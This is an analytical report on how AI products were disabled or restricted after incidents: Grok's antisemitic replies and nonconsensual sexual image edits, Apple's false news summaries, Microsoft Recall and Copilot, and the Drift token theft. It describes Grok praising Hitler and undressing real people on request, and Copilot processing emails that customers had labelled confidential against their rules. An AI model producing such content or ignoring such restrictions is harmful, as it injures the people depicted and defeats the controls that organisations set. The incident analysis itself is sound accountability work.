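At about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, xAI changed code that helped determine how the reply bot interpreted posts. According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the change accidentally brought back old instructions that the company no longer intended to use. The next day the bot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and some of its Nazi references were unprompted. xAI disabled it at about 3:13 that afternoon.

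xAI had noticed the replies that morning and immediately began investigating, so at least three hours passed before it switched the bot off. By Mace's rule of mitigating before diagnosing, it should have disabled the bot first. It still acted fast compared with most cases here, and it didn't wait for a fix.

To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see whether the behaviour changes, and blamed three instructions. One told Grok to be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. If someone tagged Grok in a thread full of hate speech, these instructions pushed it to match the thread when it should have refused. Musk had given a simpler explanation on July 9, that Grok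 was "too compliant to user prompts". That fits the replies users goaded it into, but not those in which it brought up Nazis by itself. xAI's longer account covers more of the behaviour, but the company gave no experimental results that would let outsiders check it.

The fault was in the instructions for the Grok bot on X, so xAI could disable the bot and leave Grok running elsewhere. Its statement describes disabling only the bot. X kept running, and Grok's app and website presumably did too. The app would have been a decent fallback for someone who wanted Grok's opinion of a post.

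xAI apologised late on Friday, July 11. By then it had removed the old code and reworked the system around it, and it was publishing the new system prompt on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. By the weekend the bot was answering people on X again, including some who wanted "MechaHitler" back. It had been away for less than four days.

### What xAI restricted in January 2026

In late December 2025 xAI launched a Grok feature that let users edit photos of real people by describing a change in a few words. People quickly began asking Grok to remove women's clothes or put them in sexual poses, and on X it posted the results as public replies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* that many victims complained to X and got no answer, while the pictures stayed up.

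Regulators reacted before xAI restricted anything. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on January 5 and gave it until January 9 to explain itself, according to RTTNews. On January 8 the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok. According to a January 9 announcement from Grok, only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok. Late on January 14, xAI said it had limited image editing for all users, according to Reuters' *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images* (2026).

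| Step in 2026 | What became unavailable | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| Paywall, January 9 | Image generation and editing on X for people who don't pay | Every kind of edit for subscribers, and apparently Grok's own app and website for everyone |
| National blocks, before January 14 | Grok as a whole in Indonesia and Malaysia | Grok in other countries |
| Technical block, January 14 | Edits that undress or sexualise real people, for all users | Other image tools, and any route that the block failed to catch |
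| Country limits, mid-January | Revealing images in places where they are illegal | Revealing images elsewhere |

The entry for Grok's app and website is partly an inference. *Elon Musk's xAI sued for turning three girls' real photos into AI* reports that the paywall kept the most shocking pictures from circulating on X, but the worst ones had never been posted there. It is unclear whether people with free accounts ever lost the ability to make such images, but they certainly had it by March.

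The national blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia cut off Grok's ordinary answers along with its image editing. A government can tell internet providers to block a chatbot, but only xAI could disable a single function within Grok.

The limits by country may also fail to protect the people in the photos. Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026) described the plan as stopping revealing or sexualised images where the law forbids them. If xAI applies the rule according to the user's location, a woman in London gains very little from it, because someone in a more permissive country can still upload her photo and publish the result on a worldwide network. Country limits make sense for gambling or alcohol advertising, where the person at risk is usually the customer, but here the victim and the user may live in different countries.

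### How well the January block worked

xAI's own lawyers later dated its stringent safeguards to January 20, six days after the announcement. They did so in an Amsterdam court, where the Dutch organisation Offlimits, which works on online sexual abuse, was seeking an order against xAI and X. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, describes the test that damaged xAI's case. On March 9, the company wrote to Offlimits rejecting any suggestion that Grok could still produce such material. On the same day, Offlimits uploaded a single photograph of a real person and got back a sexualised video. Grok had not checked whether the person consented.

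Two days later Offlimits wrote, in a letter quoted by PPC Land, that making illegal images was still easy with either a free or a paid account. Offlimits was a party to the case, and one successful test doesn't show how often the safeguards failed, but it is enough to refute xAI's claim that the material was now impossible to generate.

The court also noticed that xAI was making two incompatible claims, that Grok could no longer generate abuse material involving children and that nobody could give a 100% guarantee. xAI was right about the guarantee, at least for a filter. Users can keep rephrasing a request, as they did with Google Earth's image tool, and a block aimed at edited pictures may miss a video. xAI could have come much closer to a guarantee by disabling all editing of real people's photos until it could check consent.

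In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on the Grok platform. This is weaker evidence about the block, since a service can keep hosting old images after it stops making new ones. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited Reuters findings that Grok still sexualised people even when the user said those people had not consented. The article doesn't date the tests, so they may have been run in an earlier month.

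### Estimates of how many images Grok made

Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed the images that the @Grok account posted to X over 24 hours in early January. Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, 85% of everything the bot generated. The five other leading websites for such material averaged 79 new undressing images an hour. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because "sexually suggestive" is a broader category than "undressing", but a stricter definition would be unlikely to eliminate an 85-fold difference.

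The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between December 29 and January 8, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children. That is roughly 11,000 an hour over the 11 days, well above Oh's figure for a single day. The two figures may have covered different images or used different definitions. The Center presumably extrapolated from a sample, so its total depends on how it chose that sample and what it counted as sexualised.

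California's attorney general cited another analysis. According to ConsumerAffairs' *California orders xAI's Grok to halt alleged deepfake abuse*, it found that more than half of roughly 20,000 images generated between Christmas and New Year showed people in minimal clothing. The 20,000 images were almost certainly a sample of Grok's output, because at the rate Oh measured, Grok generated that many in about three hours.

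All of these are estimates by outsiders who could see only what appeared in public. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that Grok generated and spread "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This treats a central estimate as a minimum and assumes that every sexualised picture of an apparent child meets the legal definition. The true number of illegal images could be lower, but it could also be higher because people who make the worst material have good reason not to post it on X.

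### Whether a paywall makes abusers identifiable

One argument for the paywall is that it immediately took the tool away from the vast majority of X users, who don't pay. Another is that X has subscribers' card details, which in theory makes abusers easier to identify. Musk had said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, and that threat is more credible if the company knows who the person is.

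Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that this is unconvincing because users can give false details and use temporary payment methods. Ajder also pointed out that identifying users happens after the image exists and does nothing to limit the model. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, said that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. Users had turned photos from her profile into explicit images. If she is right, many of her harassers kept their access after the paywall was introduced. A spokesperson for the UK prime minister said the change turned the making of unlawful images "into a premium service".

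Cases from the following months suggest that police didn't find offenders through payment records. In Tennessee, police found Grok-made images of three girls after a tip from an anonymous user of Discord, a chat service. The OECD's *xAI Sues User for Creating Child Sexual Abuse Deepfakes with Grok AI* (2026) reports that xAI sued a South Carolina man in July 2026 for allegedly using Grok to make such material. Police had already arrested him. Ars Technica's *Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the girls' lawyers also allege that X and xAI obstructed police investigations. No court has ruled on that claim, but if it is true, the companies undermined the main argument for their paywall.

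The objection seems stronger than the defence. Identifying users might deter some people and help to convict others, but xAI could have recorded who used the tool and also blocked it from undressing anyone. The paywall reduced the number of people who could do the harm and charged the rest for access. It is less clear that this was "a money grab", as St. Clair called it, since xAI extended its restrictions to subscribers five days later.

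### Regulators and courts up to December 2026

Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on January 12. According to Digital Policy Alert, it concluded on February 3 that xAI, the company that makes Grok, was outside its jurisdiction. It then planned an audit for February and March in which its researchers would test X and Grok from accounts they controlled. On October 14 it set aside the parts of the case about protecting children from harmful content, without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still lists the case as open, with another update due this year. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to make internet providers block a site.

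In July, British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court for an order that would force xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*.

The European Commission opened its own case on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that makes very large platforms assess and reduce the risks they create. It is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions before adding them. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one of them classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission still hadn't decided the case in early December. It was also slow to act on the 2025 incident, and according to IT-Online didn't send X questions about the antisemitic posts until September 19 of that year. Ireland's Data Protection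 Commission has had a separate privacy investigation open since February.

The Dutch court moved much faster. On March 26 it ordered xAI to stop generating sexual images of people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and to stop producing child sexual abuse material there. It also told X not to offer Grok on its platform while the violations continued, so if the filter fails, X has to switch off the whole chatbot. Offlimits' lawyer reads the order as applying worldwide. The court rejected xAI's argument that responsibility lay with the users who typed the prompts, because xAI controls what Grok can do. The penalty for disobeying is €100,000 a day, but the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that it stops at €10 million, after 100 days. That is little for a business that loses billions of dollars a year on AI, so the order's force probably comes more from the precedent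 than from the fine.

On December 2 an EU ban on "nudification" systems took effect. It covers tools made for nudification and systems that companies put on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). If Grok falls under the ban, it would be for lacking such measures. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule when it hadn't finished enforcing the old ones.

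California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation the week of January 12 and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter that Friday, two days after the block for all users. In February, Bonta was still trying to confirm that the conduct had stopped, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. California does not appear to have announced a penalty since. A coalition of 35 attorneys general also wrote to xAI in January, and the US Senate unanimously passed a bill that would let victims sue over such images, as Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* reported.

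Victims have sued anyway. The three Tennessee girls filed a proposed class action in March, which their lawyers expanded in July, and the city of Baltimore also sued in March. The Irish Examiner's *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos* describes a later claim by a woman whose childhood abuse images have circulated for about 20 years. Her lawyers think this history will help prove that the victim in the AI images is a real person, which is often impossible to prove with generated pictures.

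SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and so took on these cases. Before selling shares to the public, it warned investors that investigations into the images could lead to a loss of access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past", according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). In August it had $354 million set aside for probable legal losses, according to MLex (2026). That sum covers all of SpaceX's litigation, and the share for Grok's images isn't public.

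### Why hours in one case and weeks in the other

xAI hasn't explained the difference in speed, so any explanation is an inference from what it did and what it stood to lose.

The antisemitic replies came from a defect. xAI had restored the old instructions by mistake and said the result was not intended behaviour, so nobody inside the company had to argue for keeping it. Grok made the images because users asked for them, and xAI's lawyers blamed those users. The Tennessee girls' lawyers, Lieff Cabraser (2026), allege that xAI designed and marketed the generator for sexual content and told Grok to assume "good intent" when a request included words such as "teenage" or "girl". SpaceX's filing supports a small part of this allegation. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes the filing's description of a "Spicy" image mode designed to be less reserved.

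xAI had released a tool that edited photos of real people alongside a generator that it promoted for being less restrained, and it had no reliable way to stop users from combining the two. The "Spicy" mode doesn't prove that xAI intended the abuse, since a company can sell erotic pictures of invented adults without wanting anyone to undress a schoolgirl in a photo. But the abuse looks more like a foreseeable use of the product as designed than a bug, so xAI had to decide what Grok should refuse. In July 2025, it only had to remove instructions it no longer wanted.

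Ofcom later found that unverified accounts could sometimes open age-restricted pornography on X, a fault unrelated to the original reports about Grok. X immediately changed its systems to fix it.

The two incidents also harmed different people. In July 2025 the bot published antisemitic posts under Grok's own name, which harmed Jewish users and other readers and also publicly humiliated xAI. The women and children in the edited pictures had often never used Grok. The people who requested the edits got what they wanted, and the feature was a success by any measure of use. Users also liked OpenAI's flattering update, but in that case the people who might come to regret it were at least the users themselves.

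Image editing was only days old when the abuse began, and X had worked without it in early December, so the lack of an earlier version doesn't explain the delay. xAI could have withdrawn the feature within hours and built a safer one afterwards, much as Meta removed its @-mention function in 77 hours. In July 2025, xAI went beyond restoring the previous day's code and reworked the system before letting the bot reply again. Image editing may therefore have been technically easier to switch off than the replies, even though restricting it took weeks.

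Staffing may have played a part. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. A team that small would struggle to design a filter over the holidays. Its size would matter less for removing a button, which depends more on someone with the authority to decide than on safety researchers.

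The timing of the restrictions suggests that outside pressure forced xAI to act, or at least to act sooner. xAI introduced the paywall on the day of Ofcom's deadline and the block for all users two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. The match with Ofcom's dates could be a coincidence, because public anger was growing throughout those days.

Money is the other likely reason for hesitating. xAI hasn't said how much image editing earned. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports a $177 million rise in subscription revenue from Grok and X in the first quarter of 2026, and 6.3 million paying subscribers at the end of March. Some people may have subscribed to get past the paywall, but subscriptions were already growing strongly in 2025, and the figures don't show image tools separately. According to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites, French prosecutors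 suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value.

The abusive edits were probably a tiny part of the business. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the registration document for its share sale, gives an average of about 10 billion images a month from Grok's image and video system in that quarter. At that rate, 3 million sexualised images in 11 days would be less than 0.1% of the total, although the Center's estimate may miss images made in private. On the reply bot, where Oh found that 85% of images were sexualised, a strict block would have removed most of the activity. So by acting on the first day, xAI could have given up very little of its overall output, but it would have lost most of what made the reply bot popular on X that week.

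Monthly users of Grok's AI features kept increasing after the restrictions, from about 89 million at the end of December to 117 million at the end of March. Advertising sales fell by $100 million in the same quarter. SpaceX attributed the fall to an overhaul of its tools for advertisers, and it is hard to tell whether some advertisers left because of the images. The user figures also can't be used to estimate how many users xAI would have lost by withdrawing image editing completely, because it never tried that.

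## Assistants built into phones, computers and office software: Apple, Microsoft and the European Parliament

xAI runs Grok on its own servers, so it can restrict the chatbot without asking users to do anything. Assistants built into phones, computers and office programs are more complicated. Some run on the user's own device, where their maker may need a software update to change them. If the device belongs to an employer, the employer's IT department usually has switches of its own.

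Apple took almost five weeks after a complaint from the BBC to suspend its AI summaries of news alerts, and iPhone owners then had to install the update. Microsoft withdrew Recall, which searches pictures of a user's screen, five days before its planned release in June 2024. In early 2026 Microsoft left its office assistant, Copilot, running while it fixed a fault that gave Copilot access to confidential emails. In February 2026 the European Parliament, which uses such tools but does not make them, disabled AI features on its devices before anyone had reported harm.

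### Apple's false headlines

Apple's notification summaries combine several alerts from one app into one short message. They are part of Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, and in late 2024 worked only on recent iPhones and some iPads and Macs. On November 21, 2024, the feature condensed three New York Times alerts into one that began "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest.

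Apple Intelligence reached the UK in December. That same week, a notification under the BBC's name falsely read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Police had arrested Mangione over the killing of the health insurance executive Brian Thompson. The notification's other two items, on Syria and South Korea, were accurate, which probably made the false one more believable. The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment.

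Readers who disliked the summaries could turn them off, but this did little to help the BBC, whose logo still appeared beside false headlines on other people's phones. Further summaries of BBC alerts wrongly said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, and named the world darts champion hours too early.

LBC's *Apple to update AI tools after BBC complaint over inaccurate news alerts* (2025) reported on January 7 that Apple would update the feature rather than withdraw it. In a statement quoted in Tech.co's *Apple Promises to ‘Improve’ AI News Labelling After Complaints*, Apple promised to make clearer which text was a summary and asked users to report mistakes. With a clearer label, readers would have known that the BBC hadn't written the headline, but not whether it was true. They would still have had to open the article to check, which a summary is meant to make unnecessary.

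Critics said this wasn't enough, and the mistakes continued. The following week, a summary of Washington Post alerts falsely reported "Pete Hegseth fired" and the confirmation of two Trump nominees, according to Straight Arrow's *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines*. On January 16, Apple announced it would suspend summaries for news and entertainment apps. BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* called this a rare U-turn by a company that often doesn't respond to criticism.

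### Why a function on the phone is slower to withdraw

OpenAI could replace ChatGPT's model on its own servers in about a day, but Willison (2024) understood that Apple's summaries are written on the device, by a small Apple model with about 3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. People's alerts can therefore stay on their phones, but the faulty feature is also on those phones rather than on Apple's servers.

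Apple sent the suspension first to developers, in a test version of iOS 18.3, an update to the iPhone's operating system. Everyone else had to wait for the finished version later in January. The release notes, reproduced by MacTrast, list the suspension alongside unrelated fixes to the calculator and the keyboard. Apple could not safely rush the update, because a mistake in an operating system can affect the whole phone. Each owner then had to install it, and a phone still running the old version could keep producing false headlines.

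The update probably accounts for the smaller part of the delay, though. Almost five weeks passed between the BBC's complaint and Apple's announcement, and at most about two between the announcement and the release. Apple could have avoided some of the second delay by building the feature to check a setting on its servers, known as a feature flag, before summarising anything. This would have worked on any phone with an internet connection. Apple doesn't appear to have explained why it used a full software update.

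Faults in on-device features are also harder to notice. OpenAI spotted a problem with o4-mini when flagged content rose on its own systems, but Apple presumably learns of a bad summary only when someone reports it or posts a screenshot. At the time of the BBC's complaint, Apple had not disclosed how many reports it had received.

### What Apple turned off, and how it came back

Summaries stayed on for messages, email and most other apps, now in italics to distinguish them from ordinary alerts. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) adds that Apple put a warning about errors in the settings and let users turn off summaries for a single app from the lock screen. But Apple suspended summaries for a whole category of apps, and 9to5Mac found that Disney+, Music and Shazam lost theirs too. Some entertainment apps, such as YouTube, carry news headlines,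 and suspending the whole category was presumably quicker than judging each app.

Users lost little when Apple suspended news summaries. They went back to seeing the publisher's own headline, which is already a short summary that a journalist has usually checked. This fallback was arguably better than the AI feature, which is unusual. The Verge's *iOS 18.3 is out with tweaks to AI notification summaries* reports that the update that suspended news summaries also switched Apple Intelligence on by default on supported devices, so Apple wasn't retreating from AI more generally.

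News summaries reappeared in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025 and reached all users that September, eight months after the suspension. Users now choose separately whether to get summaries for news and entertainment, for communication and social apps, and for everything else, according to an Ars Technica passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds*. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* quotes the red warning shown to anyone who picks the news option: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." News summaries also carry a footer that attributes them to Apple Intelligence.

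The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders had wanted Apple to keep the feature off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. Apple didn't wait for that, since it warns people to expect errors. It has said little about what it changed in the underlying model. Glaring errors have probably become rarer, though the best evidence is one person's memory, reported in 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*. The writer used to see about one wrong summary a week and could recall none since the feature returned. The writer also looked for public complaints and found none, even though many more people now owned phones that could run the feature.

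Complaints are a poor way to find subtler faults. *On-Device Foundational Biases* (AI Forensics, 2026) tested how Apple's on-device model summarised 200 generated news stories. The summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time when that person was white, 64% when Black, and more than 80% when Hispanic or Asian. Any one of those summaries could be accurate, so a newspaper would have no false headline to complain about, and a reader would have to compare many alerts to notice the pattern.

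### Recall, withdrawn before anyone had it

Microsoft announced Recall on May 20, 2024, as an exclusive feature of Copilot+ PCs, a new class of Windows computers due out on June 18. Recall regularly saves a picture of the screen and uses AI on the computer to make those pictures searchable, so someone who half remembers a slide or a web page can find it by describing it. The pictures stay on the computer, but they can show almost anything the user has looked at, including bank statements and private messages. An intruder who gained access to the pictures would find all of it in one place.

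People objected to Recall before its release. In early June, Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) acknowledged "a clear signal" that the company should make Recall easier to choose or refuse and improve its safeguards. Microsoft said Recall would be off unless the user turned it on. Users would also have to enrol in Windows Hello, which signs people in with a face, fingerprint or PIN, and prove they were present before searching. Microsoft added that it had encrypted the search index, which suggests the earlier design left the index readable.

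At that point Microsoft still planned to release Recall on June 18. But on June 13 it said Recall would go first to Windows Insiders, volunteers who test unfinished versions of Windows. It wanted their help to meet its standards for "quality and security" and did not name a particular flaw. Most likely, Microsoft no longer trusted a design it had begun changing less than two weeks before the planned release.

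Microsoft gave up little by stopping Recall at this point, because nobody had come to depend on it and no customer's computer held months of pictures. If Microsoft had waited until the autumn, it could have disabled Recall through an update, but it would also have had to decide what to do with the pictures already on people's disks.

Without Recall, Microsoft lost an advertised reason to buy the new computers. They still made up 15% of premium-priced laptops sold in the US in the holiday quarter of 2024, when only testers could use the feature. Nobody can tell from that figure how many more Microsoft's partners would have sold if all buyers could have used it.

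### What Microsoft redesigned

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) described the new version that September. Recall encrypts the search index and each picture, with a separate key for each picture. A security chip helps protect the keys, and Recall can use them only inside a sealed area of memory that even the computer's administrator cannot read. When the user signs in with Windows Hello and searches, Recall briefly decrypts the data inside that area and releases only the results. Permission then expires, which limits how long malware could exploit a user's sign-in. A filter, on by default, is meant to keep out passwords and national ID numbers.

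Microsoft's attack specialists spent months trying to break Recall's design, and the company hired an outside firm to do the same. David Weston, a Microsoft vice president, told SecurityWeek that the company had "never built anything on the client side this significant", meaning on users' computers. Microsoft also let users remove Recall completely, so people who distrusted the safeguards didn't have to rely on a setting staying off.

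The work took far longer than Microsoft had suggested. In June it had promised Recall to Insiders "in the coming weeks", but it didn't announce the first test release until November 22, in *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024). General release began on April 25, 2025, ten months after the original date. According to Microsoft's *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025), the company rolled Recall out gradually, still called it a preview and left the European Economic Area until later in the year.

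In early 2026 Windows Central's *You won* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft thought Recall had failed in its current form and was looking for ways to develop the idea, perhaps under another name. Microsoft has not confirmed this. If the report is right, Microsoft fixed many of the security problems during the ten-month delay, but too few people wanted a searchable record of everything they had seen.

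### Copilot and the confidential emails

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search a user's emails and documents and answer questions about them. Business customers can write rules that stop it from using anything with a particular label, such as "Confidential". In January 2026 some customers found that Copilot Chat was using labelled emails anyway. Microsoft traced this to a coding error that affected Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders.

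Customers first reported the fault on January 21. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft issued an advisory on February 3, reported on February 10 that it was rolling out a fix, and expected to finish by February 24. Unlike Apple, Microsoft could fix the fault on its own servers, so users had nothing to install. The fix still took about three weeks from the first report to start reaching customers.

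Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization* suggested that Microsoft had hurried only after the press noticed. The dates don't support this very well, because Microsoft was already distributing the fix three days before Office365ITPros, a specialist site, published its account. The rule was working by the time that site's writer tested it by sending a confidential message about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot reported finding a reference to the project but declined to reveal the message's contents.

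In its defence, Microsoft told ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*) that nobody had gained access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". Copilot had returned emails to the people who wrote them. That makes the fault much less serious than a leak between colleagues, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. Customers had written these rules to keep certain material away from an AI system, and Copilot processed that material regardless of who read the answer.

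None of the accounts describes Microsoft switching Copilot off, even partly. It could perhaps have stopped Copilot from searching the two affected folders until the fix was ready. Users would have lost some useful answers about their own correspondence, but Copilot would not have broken any customer's rule. It is unclear whether Microsoft could have done this faster than it wrote the fix. No customer appears to have announced that it turned Copilot off because of the fault, though a company could easily have turned it off without saying so publicly.

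### What administrators could turn off themselves

An administrator at a customer organisation can block Copilot for chosen users, who then see a message that chat is unavailable, according to a Microsoft notice about a change that began rolling out that January. A narrower control hides selected sites in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, from Copilot. Microsoft's later notice, *Data Loss Prevention*, lists rules that stop Copilot from processing prompts with sensitive information, sending them to an outside web search, or drawing on emails from outside the organisation.

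These controls offered little protection against the January fault. The narrow control for labelled emails was the one that had failed, and hiding SharePoint sites does not protect a mailbox. An administrator could still have blocked Copilot for staff who handled the most sensitive correspondence, but those staff would have lost it for all their other work too.

Administrators also had to know about the fault, so being able to switch the feature off didn't replace the need for a prompt warning from Microsoft. Its advisory came 13 days after the first customer reports and was easy to miss. The Office365ITPros writer, who specialises in this software and whose own organisation's account was affected, learned of it from a reader's comment.

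Administrators can stop Microsoft's Recall from saving pictures of the screen on staff computers, but they cannot turn saving on for an employee, who must opt in. This makes sense because an employer could otherwise use Recall for surveillance. After objections from corporate customers, Microsoft has also been testing an easier way for administrators to uninstall Copilot from business computers, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft stops aggressive AI push on Windows 11*.

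### The European Parliament's precaution

On Monday, February 16, 2026, the European Parliament's technical support desk emailed members to say it had disabled "built-in artificial intelligence features" on their work tablets. Politico obtained the email, and Slashdot's *EU Parliament Blocks AI Features Over Cyber, Privacy Fears* quotes Politico's report. Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* reports that the measure also covered laptops and other equipment. The features included writing assistants, virtual assistants and tools for summarising text. Email, the calendar and the main office applications stayed on, according to Ground News' *European Parliament Bars Lawmakers From AI Tools* (2026).

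The IT department disabled the features because it could not guarantee the security of the data. Some features sent information to outside servers for tasks the device could have handled itself, and the department was still working out how much they shared. Until it knew, the support desk wrote, "It is considered safer to keep such features disabled" (quoted in Whittaker, 2026, *European Parliament blocks AI on lawmakers’ devices, citing security risks*). The OECD's *European Parliament Disables AI Functions on Lawmakers' Devices Over Security Concerns* records no actual harm.

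Switching the features off seems reasonable for an institution whose members handle confidential drafts and letters from constituents. Staff can read their email without an assistant for a few months, but they can't undo a leak. The Parliament also controlled the devices, so it didn't have to wait for Apple, Microsoft or anyone else to agree that there was a problem.

The measure was probably broader than the concern behind it. The support desk objected to features that send data off the device, and said only that "some" of the tools did so. A feature that works entirely on the device would not raise that concern, but the department would have had to check every feature to know which ones it could leave on.

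Staff lost some convenience, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much. Switching the tools off could also cause harm that is harder to see if people who missed them pasted the same documents into a chatbot on their own phones, where the Parliament has no control. The support desk may have had this in mind when it advised staff to consider similar precautions on personal devices. There is no public evidence on how many followed it.

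Computing described the measure as temporary, but the Parliament doesn't appear to have announced that it has turned the features back on. The support desk acknowledged that the features keep changing and spreading to more devices, which may make the Parliament's assessment hard to finish.

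## A sales chatbot connected to its customers' systems: Drift in 2025

Drift was an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to answer visitors' questions and pass likely buyers to the sales team. To do this, it needed access to the systems where those companies kept their contacts and correspondence, above all Salesforce, a widely used service for storing customer records. In August 2025, attackers who had stolen that access used it to copy data from companies around the world. Drift's maker, Salesloft, cancelled the chatbot's access to Salesforce on August 20 but kept the chatbot running for another 16 days.

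Investigators traced the theft to Salesloft's code storage and cloud account rather than to the AI model, and reported no sign that anyone had tricked the chatbot. A simple contact form with the same access would have been just as useful to the attackers. The case matters because companies had given an AI feature wide access to their systems, and switching off the feature doesn't cancel that access.

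### Why the tokens outlive the chatbot

An administrator who connects Drift to Salesforce logs in once and approves the connection. Under OAuth, the standard such connections commonly use, Salesforce then issues Drift an access token that works for a limited time and a refresh token that Drift can exchange for a new access token. Salesforce normally accepts a valid token from whoever presents it. As Konthalapally points out in *When OAuth Tokens Go Rogue*, a thief can therefore use a copy from another computer without entering a password or passing a second login check.

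Switching off the chatbot stops Drift from using its OAuth tokens, but the thief's copies keep working until they expire or someone revokes them. Salesforce or a customer's own administrator can revoke them. Salesloft could also invalidate them from its side, and eventually did so by replacing the keys it managed centrally.

Some customers had instead connected Drift with an API key, a password-like string that they had created themselves in the other service. Salesloft couldn't cancel those keys, so it had to ask each customer to do it. The number of connections made this a large job. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the attackers stole tokens for hundreds of online services, including Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft Azure.

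### The theft

Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm hired by Salesloft, found that the attackers were inside Salesloft's GitHub account, where it stored code, from March to June 2025. They later reached Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. Salesloft published these findings in its *Trust Center*, a running log of notices. CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft hadn't explained how the attackers got into GitHub. Mandiant reported in its final summary that they used GitHub access tokens, but didn't explain how they obtained them.

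*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from August 8 to at least August 18. The attackers mainly wanted more credentials, so they searched the stolen records for anything that would give them access to another system, such as the passwords and keys people often paste into support tickets.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift on its website, published one of the most detailed accounts by a victim. An attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on August 12 and spent several days learning how the account was organised. On August 17 the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the evidence.

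*Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) describes a similar theft a day later, in which everything from the login to the deletion happened within a minute. Monitoring software from Darktrace, Foulger's employer, suggested disabling the account, but the customer had set the software to wait for a person's approval. Once the copying began, a person could not realistically have switched anything off in time to stop it.

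Google told The Hacker News that the attack might have affected more than 700 organisations. Not all of them lost data. CyberScoop includes Okta, which sells login software, among the more than 700 targets, although the attempt on Okta failed.

Many of the confirmed victims were security companies. Cloudflare found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, though it had seen no suspicious use of them. Palo Alto Networks reported in *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) that it had lost mostly business contacts, internal sales records and basic support data. Elastic, a search software company, found that its Salesforce records were safe but that one email account had been exposed through Drift Email, a separate function.

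### Several companies with a switch each

OpenAI could roll back ChatGPT, and xAI could disable Grok's replies, without another company's help. With Drift, control was split among at least four parties, so no single party could shut off everything.

| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they cut | What stayed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 20 | Salesloft, with Salesforce | All live tokens linking Drift to Salesforce | The chatbot, its other connections, and the option to reconnect to Salesforce |
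| August 25 | Cloudflare | Its own Drift account and all its Salesloft software | Drift at other companies |
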